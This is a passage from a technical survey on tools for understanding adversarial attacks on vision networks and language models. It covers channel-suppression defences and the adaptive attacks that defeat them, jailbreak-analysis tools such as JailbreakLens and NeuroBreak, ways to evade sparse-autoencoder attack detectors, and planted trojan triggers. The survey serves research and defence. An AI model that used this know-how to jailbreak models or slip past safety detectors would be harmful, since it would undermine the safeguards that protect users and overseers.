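| Newly attacked images | 50 | 58 | 52 |

Restoration and insertion both show that the ten channels carried much of the original attack's effect. On the old attacked images, disabling these channels seems to raise robust accuracy from 5% to 56%. But the new attack fools the altered network on 822 of the 880 images it classifies correctly, or 93%, compared with 94% for the original network. The altered network still classifies 58 images correctly under attack, compared with 52 for the original, a difference that could easily be chance.

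These results are consistent. PGD follows the gradient, and it relied on the ten channels because changing them raised the loss quickly. When those channels were disabled, it followed the gradient through others. Suri and Evans' attacks through single channels suggest that real networks often have such alternatives. The analyst in the example has learned how one attack worked but hasn't found a part whose removal would protect the network.

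If the new attack had failed much more often, the analyst would first need to rule out gradient masking. It also makes sense to count an image as robust only if every attack, including the old one, fails on it, since an attacker can use whichever works.

Retraining makes the result harder to interpret because it changes every channel. A fair control is a second network retrained in the same way with random channels removed. Even if the first network is more robust than the control, the removed channels may not have carried the original attack, so showing that they did still requires restoration.

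### What the designers of the visual tools tested

The designers left most of these experiments for later. Das and colleagues planned to let Bluff's users delete a neuron and immediately see how the pathways and the prediction changed. Cao and colleagues called targeted defences an important next step for AEVis.

Li and colleagues came closer. They treat the band gap as equivalent to a substitution that is an insertion test for one channel, but their tool ranks channels by the gap rather than by the result of the substitution.

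The two experts who tried Li and colleagues' tool each proposed an experiment after seeing the plane image that the network misclassified as a car. One suggested masking the wheels and fine-tuning the network so that it would learn other features of cars, which could test whether relying less on wheels makes it more robust. The other suggested pasting a car's wheels into a picture of a plane, which would test whether wheels can sway the label. Li and colleagues report no results for either experiment.

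The masking experiment would need a control network, fine-tuned on images with patches of the same size masked elsewhere, and new attacks on both networks. The experiment should also include classes other than planes and cars. The expert who suggested pasting suspected that wheels might help the network tell cars from cats, even though they are unreliable for telling cars from planes. If so, training the network to ignore wheels could make other pairs of classes easier to confuse.

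### Do critical paths reflect the image?

AEVis identifies critical channels by keeping as few as possible while preserving the prediction, which in effect tests removing most of the network at once. Khakzar and colleagues questioned whether a set found this way reflects how the network normally processes the image.

Removing one neuron can complicate the test by activating another. Suppose a neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, and the image gives $a=1$ and $b=2$, so the output is zero. If we remove the neuron that supplies $b$, the output rises to 1, and the prediction may now depend on a neuron that had not responded to the image before.

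Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning algorithm that deliberately exploits this. It scores each neuron by the magnitude of its activation multiplied by its gradient. It then removes the lowest-scoring neurons that are still active and recomputes the scores. It never removes inactive neurons, so they can become active later. The researchers ran it on a VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images until a tenth of the neurons were left. About 69% of those had originally been inactive.

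The algorithm was designed to fail, so the 69% shows how badly a method can do while still preserving a prediction. An ordinary method may do much better. DGR's share was only about 8%, but this depended on starting every gate at 1. When the gates started at random values, the selected paths moved further from the neurons the image had activated.

Khakzar and colleagues recommend choosing neurons by their contribution to the output instead. One of their two measures is

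$$c_j = a_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \Phi(\alpha a_j)}{\partial a_j}\, d\alpha ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the network's output and $a_j$ is the neuron's activation. The integral averages the gradient as the activation rises from zero to its actual value, and they approximated it in 50 steps. An inactive neuron scores zero by definition. For a picture of a bird, the top neuron in the last convolutional layer responded to features of a bird's eye, while the top neurons from the pruning methods responded to unrelated features.

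A contribution score explains the output for one image, but an attack's effect is the difference between the outputs for two images, so a high score doesn't show that a neuron carried the attack. An analyst using AEVis can easily count the datapath channels that were inactive when the intact network processed the same image, and treat those as suspect. The analyst can then test the others by restoration.

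### Suppressing channels as a defence

Several research groups have tested a version of the robustness claim by building networks that automatically weaken suspicious activations. Two early defences of this kind are kWTA, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, and SAP, which keeps a random selection that favours large ones. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, tested both on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Both looked strong under 20-step PGD, with robust accuracy of 50.72% for kWTA and 46.35% for SAP. Attacks adapted to them by averaging over several gradients reduced robust accuracy to 16.72% and 19.98%, respectively.

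Bai and colleagues based their own defence, channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), on a pattern much like the one Yan and colleagues saw in the last layer's channels. Attacked images often activated channels that clean images of the same class rarely used, and adversarial training only partly corrected this.

CAS adds a small classifier to a late layer, which learns a weight $M_{kc}$ for each channel $k$ and class $c$. The network then multiplies the channel's whole grid of activations $f_k$ by that weight:

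$$\tilde f_k = M_{kc}\, f_k .$$

During training, $c$ is the true label. Afterwards the true label is unknown, so CAS uses the small classifier's prediction. Combined with adversarial training, CAS raised robust accuracy from 46.50% to 48.88% under 20-step PGD and from 48.97% to 53.33% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Bai and colleagues also trained a network with the extra classifier but without the multiplication. It scored only 44.20% and 46.27% on the same two attacks, so the gain under these attacks came from reweighting the channels.

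The weak spot is the small classifier itself. If an attacker fools it, CAS amplifies the channels that count for the wrong class. Bai and colleagues had attacked the final label and the small classifier together, with the balance between them fixed. Yan and colleagues tried several balances on a version with two such classifiers and kept the most damaging. With 100-step PGD, they found the following:

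| Target of the attack | Robust accuracy with CAS |
|---|---|
| Final label only | 88.24% |
| Both, with the small classifiers weighted 1 | 56.02% |
| Both, with the small classifiers weighted 10 | 47.70% |
| One small classifier only | 43.22% |

An otherwise similar network without CAS scored 44.72%. The first row is also suspicious, because the network was slightly more accurate under attack (88.24%) than on clean images (86.73%), which suggests that the network's gradient was misleading.

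Yan and colleagues' alternative, CIFS, uses the two most likely classes to decide which channels to suppress, so the true class often still influences the choice when the top prediction is wrong. Under their strongest 100-step attack, its accuracy was 48.7%. But much of its advantage over the plain network came from less overfitting late in training. When they compared each network at its best point in training, CIFS led only 49.76% to 49.47%, and in a larger network it trailed 52.03% to 54.17%. With TRADES in place of standard adversarial training, adding CIFS lowered robust accuracy from 48.83% to 43.65%. If the suppressed channels were the main weak point, suppressing them should help more consistently. Yan and colleagues acknowledge they can't fully explain why adjusting channels improves robustness.

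*Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022) compares automobiles, a robust class, with a less robust class. The more active channels usually also had larger weights for the correct label in the automobile class, but not in the less robust one. This mismatch might cause the weakness, but images that are hard to classify could also produce both the mismatch and the weakness.

*Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (Kim, 2023) compared CAS and CIFS with a newer defence, FSR. FSR separates activations that help the correct prediction from those that mislead it, then adjusts the misleading ones instead of discarding them. The advantage of CAS over plain adversarial training shrank as the tests became stricter. It was 6.1 percentage points under the Carlini–Wagner attack, 3.5 under 100-step PGD, 1.0 when the network had to classify an image correctly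 under four different attacks, and 0.1 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that includes Auto-PGD and FAB.

All three groups tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, but Yan and colleagues ran only two of its four attacks, on 2,000 images. The figures for Bai and colleagues and for Yan and colleagues come from the end of training.

| Tested by | Adversarial training alone | With CAS | With CIFS | With FSR |
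|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 41.90% | 44.74% | – | – |
| Yan and colleagues | 44.00% | 42.70% | 46.20% | – |
| Kim | 44.11% | 44.23% | 43.94% | 46.41% |

Each defence gained more than two points when its designers tested it. When another group tested CAS or CIFS, the change was between −1.3 and +0.1 points. Yan and colleagues used 2,000 images, which gives each of their figures a margin of error of about two points, so CAS may do no harm, but other groups have not reproduced its benefit. FSR's gain comes from Kim's own test.

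Kim also trained a version of FSR that discarded the misleading activations. It scored 44.96% under AutoAttack, less than one point above adversarial training alone. When a trained FSR network passed on only the misleading activations, without adjusting them, it still classified 28.39% of attacked images correctly. Activations that contribute to errors can therefore also contain information that the network needs, and deleting them removes that information too.

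A gentler approach is to keep the suspected channels but make them less sensitive to attacks. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly attacks change each channel, and trained networks so that the most sensitive channels respond similarly to clean and attacked images. Adversarial training also reduces this sensitivity, but it changes much else in the network, so the lower sensitivity may be a result of greater robustness as well as a cause.

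Stevinson and colleagues' 2025 experiment with superposition comes closer to the evidence needed to support a claim about robustness. They removed the overlap between features, a suspected cause of vulnerability, and then attacked the new network without success, though the network was small and artificial.

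## Applying the method to detectors, transformers and language models

Ranking channels and then restoring them makes sense for a network that has channels and gives each image one label. For other networks, the analyst first has to decide which internal unit to examine, what counts as a small change to the input and what counts as a failure.

| Network | Unit | Small change | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
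| Convolutional classifier | Channel | Limit on pixel changes | Wrong label |
| Object detector | Feature map, candidate box | Limit on pixel changes | Missed, moved, invented or mislabelled box |
| Vision transformer | Token, attention head | Limit on pixel changes, or a small area | Wrong label, or wasted computation |
| Language model | Token, attention head, neuron, learned feature | Number of tokens changed | Unwanted response |

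### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels it. A predicted box usually counts as correct if it has the right label and its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error an attack caused. If an attack moves a 100 × 100 pixel box sideways by 40 pixels, the old and new boxes share 6,000 of the 14,000 pixels they cover, a ratio of 0.43. The score then includes one missed object and one false detection, although the detector found the object and labeled it correctly.

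DetectorDetective, by Vellaichamy and colleagues, helps the user see where in the detector such errors appear. The user picks a photograph from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and sees it beside a copy attacked with PGD. The tool follows both through the three modules of Faster R-CNN:

1. The feature pyramid network turns the image into five sets of feature maps, P2 to P6. P2 captures fine detail, and P6 captures large objects.
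2. The region proposal network uses these to make objectness maps, which estimate where there are objects, and anchor delta maps, which adjust the position and shape of standard boxes. It passes on at most 1,000 boxes.
3. The region-of-interest head scores and labels the boxes, discards those below a threshold and keeps at most 100.

In the clearest example, the detector found a kite in the original photograph but falsely detected many objects in the sky of the attacked copy. P2 responded only to the kite before the attack, and to scattered patches of sky afterwards. The objectness map showed the same scattered pattern, so the disturbance was already visible in the first module. In a photograph of a train, the attack left the label correct but moved the box. The P2 maps looked much alike before and after the attack. The clear difference was in the anchor delta map for P6, where the active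 area had tilted away from the horizontal rails.

The third example, a bear that the detector labelled as a dog, is harder to interpret. Vellaichamy and colleagues first write that the saliency maps emphasise the lower half of the face in both images and that the attack reduces the emphasis on the eyes. Later they write that it reduces the emphasis on the lower half of the face. Both accounts come from visually inspecting the maps. Restoring the clean P2 activations at the eyes and at the lower half of the face, one region at a time, would be a better way to choose between them.

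None of the three examples involves a missed object, and Vellaichamy and colleagues don't give the perturbation budget. To explain a missed object, an analyst would need to check whether the proposal network failed to suggest a box or the final module discarded it. With a threshold of 0.5, lowering a box's score from 0.52 to 0.48 removes it, so the feature maps may barely change when the detector misses a pedestrian.

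### Vision transformers

A vision transformer turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers called a token. A 224 × 224 image cut into 16 × 16 patches gives 196 tokens, and the model adds a class token that gathers information for the final label. Attention heads move information between tokens. In the notation of *A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026), attention is

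$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

Each token has a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. For each token, the softmax turns the matches between its query and every key into weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to average the values. With 197 tokens, a single head has 38,809 attention weights, and the widely used ViT-Base has 144 heads.

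A vulnerability map still works for a vision transformer because it needs only the image and the predicted probabilities. If the model computes its logits from the class token with one linear layer, the exact terms $C_k$ also apply, and that layer's inputs take the place of channels. Receptive-field masks are less reliable because attention can bring information from anywhere in the image into any token.

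Attention appears to be one route for attacks. In *STRAP-ViT*, Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied adversarial patches, which are small areas of an image that the attacker can change without limit. They report that a patch draws the model's attention and corrupts the class token, and that the tokens it covers have different statistics from the others. Their defence transforms the suspicious tokens and keeps accuracy under four patch attacks within 2–3% of the accuracy on clean images. An attacker who knew about the defence might be able to design a patch whose tokens have ordinary statistics.

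*PatchGuard* (2025) reports a related pattern in brain scans. It sorts the scans into five groups by how widely attention spreads in ViT-Base's last layer, and finds that attacks do less damage where attention is more spread out. The paper argues that narrow attention makes a network easier to attack. Changing a token's value by 1 changes the head's output by 0.9 if the token has a weight of 0.9, but by only about 0.005 if all 197 tokens have equal weights. This argument fits patch attacks better than PGD, which can alter every token. Because the weights add up to 1, shifting every value by 1 in the same direction shifts the output by 1 however widely attention spreads.

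Pictures of attention can also suggest more than they establish. *VLMShield* (2026) shows the class token's attention concentrating on the garage and living room in an image, and argues that it also concentrates on adversarial perturbations. The supporting measure is how often the class token is the main collector of information. This is 100% on both an ordinary benchmark and a set of attacks, so it can't distinguish attacked images from ordinary ones.

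An attack can succeed without changing the predicted label. Some vision transformers save computation by dropping unimportant tokens or switching off heads. *A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* covers attacks that undo this saving. An analyst studying these attacks would compare the tokens and heads in use at each layer.

*AttentionViz* (2023) presents a tool to help understand attention in general. It draws a head's queries and keys in one shared scatterplot and gives an overview of all the heads. No published visual tool seems to trace an optimised attack through a vision transformer's heads as AEVis does through channels. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) compares models layer by layer, but on common distortions such as blur rather than optimised attacks. Models fine-tuned on a distortion tended to reach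 the right answer in an earlier layer, but the improvement didn't carry over to other families of distortion.

### What counts as a small change to text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can insert, delete or replace a token, but can't change it by 1%. The usual limit on an attack is therefore set in edit distance, the smallest number of these edits that turns one text into another. Edit distance is a rough guide to how much the meaning changes, since adding "not" takes one edit and can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

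PGD's small steps don't work here either. The attacker can use gradients to find promising replacements, but has to run the model to see what each one does. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 15-token prompt has about 1.5 million single-token replacements.

An open-ended response has no single correct label, so researchers often use another model to judge it, and that model's mistakes affect the results. The same prompt can also produce different responses, so one failure after a change in wording doesn't show that the change caused it. The analyst should run both versions many times and compare their failure rates. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool for comparing a language-model agent's successful and failed runs on identical inputs.

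### Grouping the prompts that fail

Visual tools for language models often start with groups of prompts, much as image tools start with classes. *JailbreakLens* (2024) analyses the components and keywords of prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards, and lets the user edit the prompts to check a suspected pattern.

*AdversaFlow* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) follows Llama 2 through repeated rounds of safety training. In each round, a second model writes test prompts and a third scores the responses. A scatterplot places similar prompts near each other, and a flow diagram connects five types of risk to six levels of response, from refusal at level 0 to full compliance at level 5. In one case study, an expert noticed that training had concentrated on one type of risk while most of the worst remaining responses involved another, so the expert changed the mix of prompts.

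The tool also ranks prompts by how much the response level $l_n$ changes between rounds:

$$F = \sum_{n=2}^{N} |l_n - l_{n-1}| .$$

A prompt with levels 0, 5, 0 and 5 scores 15, but one at level 5 every time scores zero. The ranking therefore finds prompts on which the model is inconsistent and misses those on which it always fails.

Deng and colleagues tested the result on 384 prompts from another dataset. Twenty automatic rounds lowered the attack success rate from 87.2% to 48.7%. Five more automatic rounds lowered it to 48.4%, compared with 44.3% when the expert steered the training. The expert's changes prevented about 16 more successful attacks, though this was a single comparison. The average toxicity score was almost the same with the changes (0.146) as without them (0.145).

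### Looking inside a language model

Unlike AdversaFlow, *NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows the model's internal activity, in this case that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It trains a simple classifier on each layer's activations to recognise harmful content. The classifiers' accuracy rises from 76% in early layers to as high as 93% in later ones. NeuroBreak also draws successful and failed attacks as two bands running through the layers. An expert saw the bands separate in the middle layers and chose layer 11 for closer study.

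A neuron here adds $m_i\mathbf{w}_i$ to the layer's output, where $m_i$ is its activation and $\mathbf{w}_i$ its output weights. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the direction of length 1 that the classifier associates with harmful content, NeuroBreak computes the neuron's "character" $S_i$ and its "behavior" $A_i$:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}}{\|\mathbf{w}_i\|}, \qquad A_i = m_i\,(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}) = m_i\,\|\mathbf{w}_i\|\,S_i .$$

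A neuron's character depends only on the weights, while its behavior also depends on the prompt. The last expression shows that the two have opposite signs exactly when the activation is negative. So if a neuron's behavior changes from protective to harmful between two groups of prompts, its activation has changed sign.

These labels describe a neuron's direct effect within its own layer, which can differ from its effect on the final response. When the expert switched off the neurons marked as harmful in layer 32, the model's internal state moved towards safety. But switching off such neurons in every layer lowered the safety score from about 0.6 to 0.5. The expert suspected that some of them support protective neurons in later layers.

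### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is the closest equivalent of a datapath for a language model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the parts of each layer that process tokens separately. It uses features that are rarely active and often easier to interpret than neurons.
2. They run it on a prompt, correct its errors and hold the original model's attention weights fixed.
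3. They draw a node for each active feature, input token, error and likely output. An edge from $s$ to $t$ has the value $A_{s\to t} = a_s w_{s\to t}$, the source's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection.
4. They remove nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

The values of the edges into a feature add up to its total input, so an analyst can see each source's contribution. With the default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes but only 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which the analyst explores in an interactive viewer.

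The graph describes the substitute, which may work differently from the original. Without the error correction, the largest substitute for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The correction makes the outputs match on the prompt under study, but the mechanisms may still differ. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also change features and check whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. It generally did, with some deviations.

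Holding attention fixed can hide the cause of a successful attack. In one example, the model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after seeing its first letter. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. If an altered word fools a model by changing where it attends, the graph will include the resulting changes but not their cause.

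Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a public version for open-weight models. Users can set a feature's value and see how the output changes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts images as well as text. Human experts still assemble the final circuit.

An analyst can study a change in wording by comparing the graphs before and after it. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) describes making a graph for each version of a prompt and finding the features whose activations vary most.

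Such comparisons need a baseline, because graphs also differ for other reasons. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, on one task, circuits in Qwen2.5-7B shared 74.9% of their edges before and after the instructions were reworded. As a baseline, circuits traced from two halves of the same data shared only 65–70%, and random circuits shared less than 5%. The rewording therefore changed the circuit no more than a different sample of examples did. An optimised attack might change the circuit more than ordinary rewording does.

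The published case studies for these visual tools use Llama 2, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and other older or smaller models. None of these studies appears to cover the leading models of late 2026.

### Can small changes alter the features but not the output?

Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton and Lewis used on image classifiers, also offer an alternative to neurons in language models. They turn a layer's activations $h$ into features $z$ and then rebuild the activations:

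$$z = \phi(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}.$$

The function $\phi$ sets most features to zero. People or other models label the remaining features by the texts that activate them. Relying on these labels as evidence is risky if a trivial edit to the text can replace most of the active features.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 by changing or adding one token. They measured the share of the $k$ most active features that stayed the same:

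$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|I_k(z)\cap I_k(z')|}{k},$$

where $I_k$ is the set of the $k$ most active features. In their main test, on Gemma 2 9B, optimised changes reduced the overlap to roughly 20–30%. Other changes nearly doubled the overlap with an unrelated text. When the researchers targeted single features, they could change over 60% of the chosen ones, and about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. They consistently failed only when trying to activate the features least active on the original text, many of which probably never activate at all.

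Harmless edits account for part of the effect. Replacing one word with a synonym changed around 30% of the top features (the overlap was 66–73%), but it never switched any of the individually chosen features on or off.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues checked whether the model itself had changed by training simple classifiers on its activations to detect broad properties, such as whether a headline was about business. The attacks raised the rate at which these classifiers missed the property by at most 4.5 percentage points. The model's summaries of the text also rarely mentioned the altered token, though they sometimes differed.

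This is weaker than showing that the output stayed the same. Changing "Bank raises rates" to "Bank cuts rates" leaves a headline about business but reverses the news, and some features ought to change. A stricter test would look for the largest change in features among edits that barely affect the model's predictions:

$$\max_{x'}\; \big(1-\text{overlap}(z,z')\big) \quad\text{such that}\quad D\big(p(\cdot\mid x),\,p(\cdot\mid x')\big)\le\tau .$$

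Here $D$ measures the difference between the model's output probabilities for the two texts, and $\tau$ is a small limit. Li, Srinivas and colleagues limited the number of edited tokens but not the change in output, so their results show that the features are fragile under small edits, but not how fragile they are when the output stays fixed.

That fragility matters for defences that rely on the features. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes detecting attacks on a vision-language model with the features whose average score on attacked images most exceeds their average on clean ones. An attacker who knew which features the detector used could try to keep them inactive. The high success rate at switching off features in text models suggests that this might work, but it would need to be tested on images.

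*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Inserting autoencoders into Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 made attacks designed for the original models less effective, and more so when the autoencoder kept fewer features active. However, the experiments focused on attacks transferred between the original and altered models, rather than attacks optimised and tested on the altered model itself.

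## Evidence that people find weak points with these tools

The most direct way to test whether these tools help people find weak points in a network is to compare how many real ones people find with and without a tool. Most published evaluations measure something easier, such as whether an expert likes the tool or a student learns from it.

### Trials with experts

Liu and colleagues evaluated AEVis with the two experts who had helped set its requirements. The experts had already tried several prototypes and asked for changes, and they worked on contest images they knew well. One analysed the white-box attack on ResNet-101, and the other the transferred attack on VGG-16.

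This trial shows that experienced users can build a detailed explanation of an error with AEVis, but not whether they could have done so without it. One expert said the tool helped him find causes "quickly and effectively", but Liu and colleagues report no times. In the VGG-16 case, the expert had to use his own knowledge to choose a layer, a difficulty AEVis was supposed to remove. The later quantitative test of AEVis measured its datapath extraction, not how people use it.

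Li and colleagues recruited two research scientists who specialised in adversarial deep learning and had not worked on the paper. In sessions of about 90 minutes, the team guided each expert through cases the team had already solved and paused at the main findings for comments, so the experts were judging findings rather than making their own.

Both experts liked the tool. One said that his colleagues usually make their visual evidence with separate pieces of Python code, which slows them down, and that the linked views were easier to work with. That is plausible, but nobody timed the two ways of working. Neither expert questioned the explanation of channel 403 in the published comments, although the arithmetic of the final layer gives reason to doubt that this channel helped the attack. People may accept a plausible explanation when its proponents lead them through it, so the experts' approval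 is weak evidence that the explanation is correct.

Two users are also too few to estimate a success rate. Even if only 22% of analysts could find the cause of an error with a tool, two chosen at random would both succeed about 5% of the time.

Das and colleagues report usage scenarios for Bluff but no user study. The scenarios show that the designers could find interesting patterns with their own tool, but not how often a new user would find them.

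### What learners gained from AdvEx

You and colleagues ran the only one of these studies that scored its participants. They recruited 12 people from a local university who knew some machine learning but little about adversarial attacks. The study had four steps:

1. Participants took a quiz with four questions on basic machine learning and five on material that AdvEx teaches.
2. They spent five minutes on a tutorial, which included an explanation of adversarial attacks.
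3. They explored FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10 freely for up to 30 minutes.
4. They took a second quiz, with the nine original questions and ten new ones on material that AdvEx teaches.

You et al. excluded two participants who scored below 50% on the basic questions in the first quiz. The other ten used the tool for about 16 minutes on average. Their average score on the taught material rose from 50% (2.5 of 5 correct) to 93.33% (14 of 15). With all 12 participants included, the average rose from 51.67% to 90%. The ten participants' scores on the basic questions hardly changed, from 85% to 82.5%, so the improvement probably didn't come from trying harder on the second quiz.

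The participants clearly learned something, but the study had no comparison group, so the views may not be the reason. The tutorial and the written background in AdvEx could have taught much of the material. The first quiz also showed participants what to look for, and the ten new questions may have been easier than the original five.

You et al. explain that they had no suitable tool to compare AdvEx with. An earlier teaching tool, Adversarial-Playground, does only a small part of what AdvEx does, and Bluff focuses on the inside of the network. But they could have compared AdvEx with a good written explanation by having a second group spend the same time reading one.

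They also interviewed seven experts, six of whom had taught the subject and two of whom had helped set the design goals. Each expert had 30 minutes to explore each of two attacks, FGSM and ZOO, on four networks, with a list of suggested tasks. All seven were positive. One noticed that ResNet did better than VGG against FGSM but not against ZOO. This is a real observation about robustness, but the bars showing robust accuracy would be enough to make it. The experts also sometimes had trouble telling which images the network had misclassified before the attack, which anyone looking for the attack's effects needs to know.

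Learning how attacks work is different from finding a particular network's weakness. Someone could get full marks on the AdvEx quiz and still have no idea why a certain ResNet mistakes cats for dogs. A teacher can write the quiz answers in advance because facts about an attack, such as FGSM's use of the sign of the gradient, apply to every network. An analyst looking for a weakness in one network doesn't know beforehand what it is or whether it exists.

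### Planting a flaw for people to find

To score a search for weaknesses, experimenters need to know which weaknesses the network has. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore planted the flaws themselves. They used trojans, which are hidden associations between a trigger in the image and a wrong label. For example, they relabelled some training images containing forks as "cicada", so the network learned to associate forks with cicadas.

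They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, which lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points.

| Type of trigger | Trojans | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | 4 | Smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | 4 | Elephant-skin texture makes it answer "ice cream" | 82–100% |
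| Object already in the photograph | 4 | Fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

Casper and colleagues then tested nine methods that generate or select images to reveal what pushes a network towards a given class. They showed the images to 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from a different method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

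The best single method led people to the right answer 49% of the time. Combining all nine methods did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. No method worked for the style trojans.

Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each neuron in the layer before the output and made synthetic images for the ten that raised the target class's logit most. These images helped people less than synthetic images for the output neuron itself, which is directly relevant to tools that show individual channels. Casper and colleagues suggest that several neurons usually detect a trigger together, and that many of the images showed irrelevant features. The participants saw only a page of images, whereas users of Bluff or AEVis can also compare clean and attacked images and follow connections between layers.

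Casper and colleagues also gave the same questions to an automated judge, CLIP, a model that matches images with text. People did better and more consistently than CLIP. In a separate test, they ran 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a patch trigger, and most of the methods struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector did.

### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that grew out of the benchmark. One challenge was to beat the 49% record. Yun and colleagues did so by training an image generator to produce patches that fool the network.

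The other challenge was to identify four secret trojans using any method. Their triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and they worked on only 18–40% of images. Of the five entries, two identified all four triggers, two identified three and one identified only the spoon. So researchers who could choose their own methods and test their ideas on the network did well, even without a list of possible answers.

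Only two entries got a perfect score, Yun and colleagues' and *TextCAVs* (2024). TextCAVs measures how sensitive a class is to concepts described in words. The user can type in "spoon", see how strongly it affects the class and then try another idea. But TextCAVs came third in the challenge to help crowdworkers, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. A method can therefore work well for an expert testing ideas but less well for someone who sees only its output.

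Both methods can also compare the trojaned network with a clean one, which makes the planted association easier to see. An analyst looking for natural weaknesses usually has no clean network to compare against.

### How far the results carry over

A trojan is easier to find than most adversarial weaknesses because the same visible trigger works on many images and the network learns a strong association with it. PGD, by contrast, computes a different perturbation for each image, and it may not resemble anything a person could name. Casper and colleagues warn that finding trojans may be much easier than debugging a real network. Their crowdworkers also chose from eight options, which an analyst wouldn't have.

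The failure on style trojans may be the most relevant result for adversarial examples. Like most adversarial perturbations, a style change affects the whole image and doesn't add a distinct object. If people can't recognise such a texture, they may find a faint perturbation even harder. This is only an analogy, because nobody in the study looked for adversarial perturbations.

None of the studies of AEVis, Bluff, AdvEx or Li and colleagues' tool compares analysts who have the tool with analysts who don't. The trojan benchmark compares sets of pictures with one another and with guessing. It is unclear whether anyone has run a controlled comparison for adversarial vulnerability, so the claim that visual tools help people find these weak points still lacks direct experimental support.

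### AI agents as users of visual tools

Software agents may soon use these tools too. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (Stähle, Jansen op de Haar et al., 2025) reviewed 90 systems in which people and software share the analysis, and found that the software agents had little autonomy. *WidgetVA* (Chen, Tang et al., 2026) tested whether vision-language models can operate the charts themselves, using 516 tasks with a single chart and 608 with several linked charts. The agent can filter, zoom and select data, and has up to 16 turns to answer.

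Chen and colleagues gave the same models different amounts of help. The table shows the average answer scores (out of 100) for people and for the best model, GPT-5.6-Luna.

| Condition | One chart | Linked charts |
|---|---|---|
| Model without tools | 45.0 | 47.0 |
| Model with a plain list of tools | 61.4 | 51.0 |
| Model with tools organised by chart | 67.7 | 58.1 |
| Same, with standard procedures to follow | 72.6 | 60.7 |
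| People | 74.8 | 57.1 |

The model scored close to people on single charts and slightly above them on linked charts. But the human score comes from two people who did a tenth of the tasks, so a gap of a few points means little. The tasks most like looking for an unknown weakness are the open-ended ones, which specify neither the finding nor the steps. On these tasks, the model scored 56.6 on single charts and people scored 66.5. Both did poorly on linked charts, where the model scored 35.3 and people scored 33.9.

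The studies of human analysts lack a condition without tools. A comparison that includes one, with AI agents, shows that tools don't always help. On linked charts, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 39.2 without tools and 37.6 with a plain list of them. Even an agent that uses the charts correctly can draw the wrong conclusion. In one task, GPT-5.6-Luna filtered and sorted the bars as required, then answered "West" when the correct answer was "East".

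The benchmark uses ordinary data tables, such as sales or weather records, and none of its tasks involves a neural network under attack. Chen and colleagues also didn't test an agent that analyses the data with its own code. They argue that charts leave a record that a person can follow and correct, which is a good reason to use them even if code proves just as accurate.

### An experiment that would settle the question

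A decisive study would combine a planted weakness with a comparison group. The weakness should be something that an ordinary attack can exploit, unlike a visible trojan. Ilyas and colleagues' work on non-robust features suggests a way to make one:

1. Add a faint striped pattern to half the truck photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set, changing each colour value by at most 4/255.
2. Train several networks on these images and several control networks on the original images.
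3. Add the stripes to clean test images of other classes. Keep a striped network only if it now labels many of them as trucks and the control networks don't.
4. Attack all the networks with PGD at 8/255, and check that the attack pushes more images towards "truck" in the striped networks.
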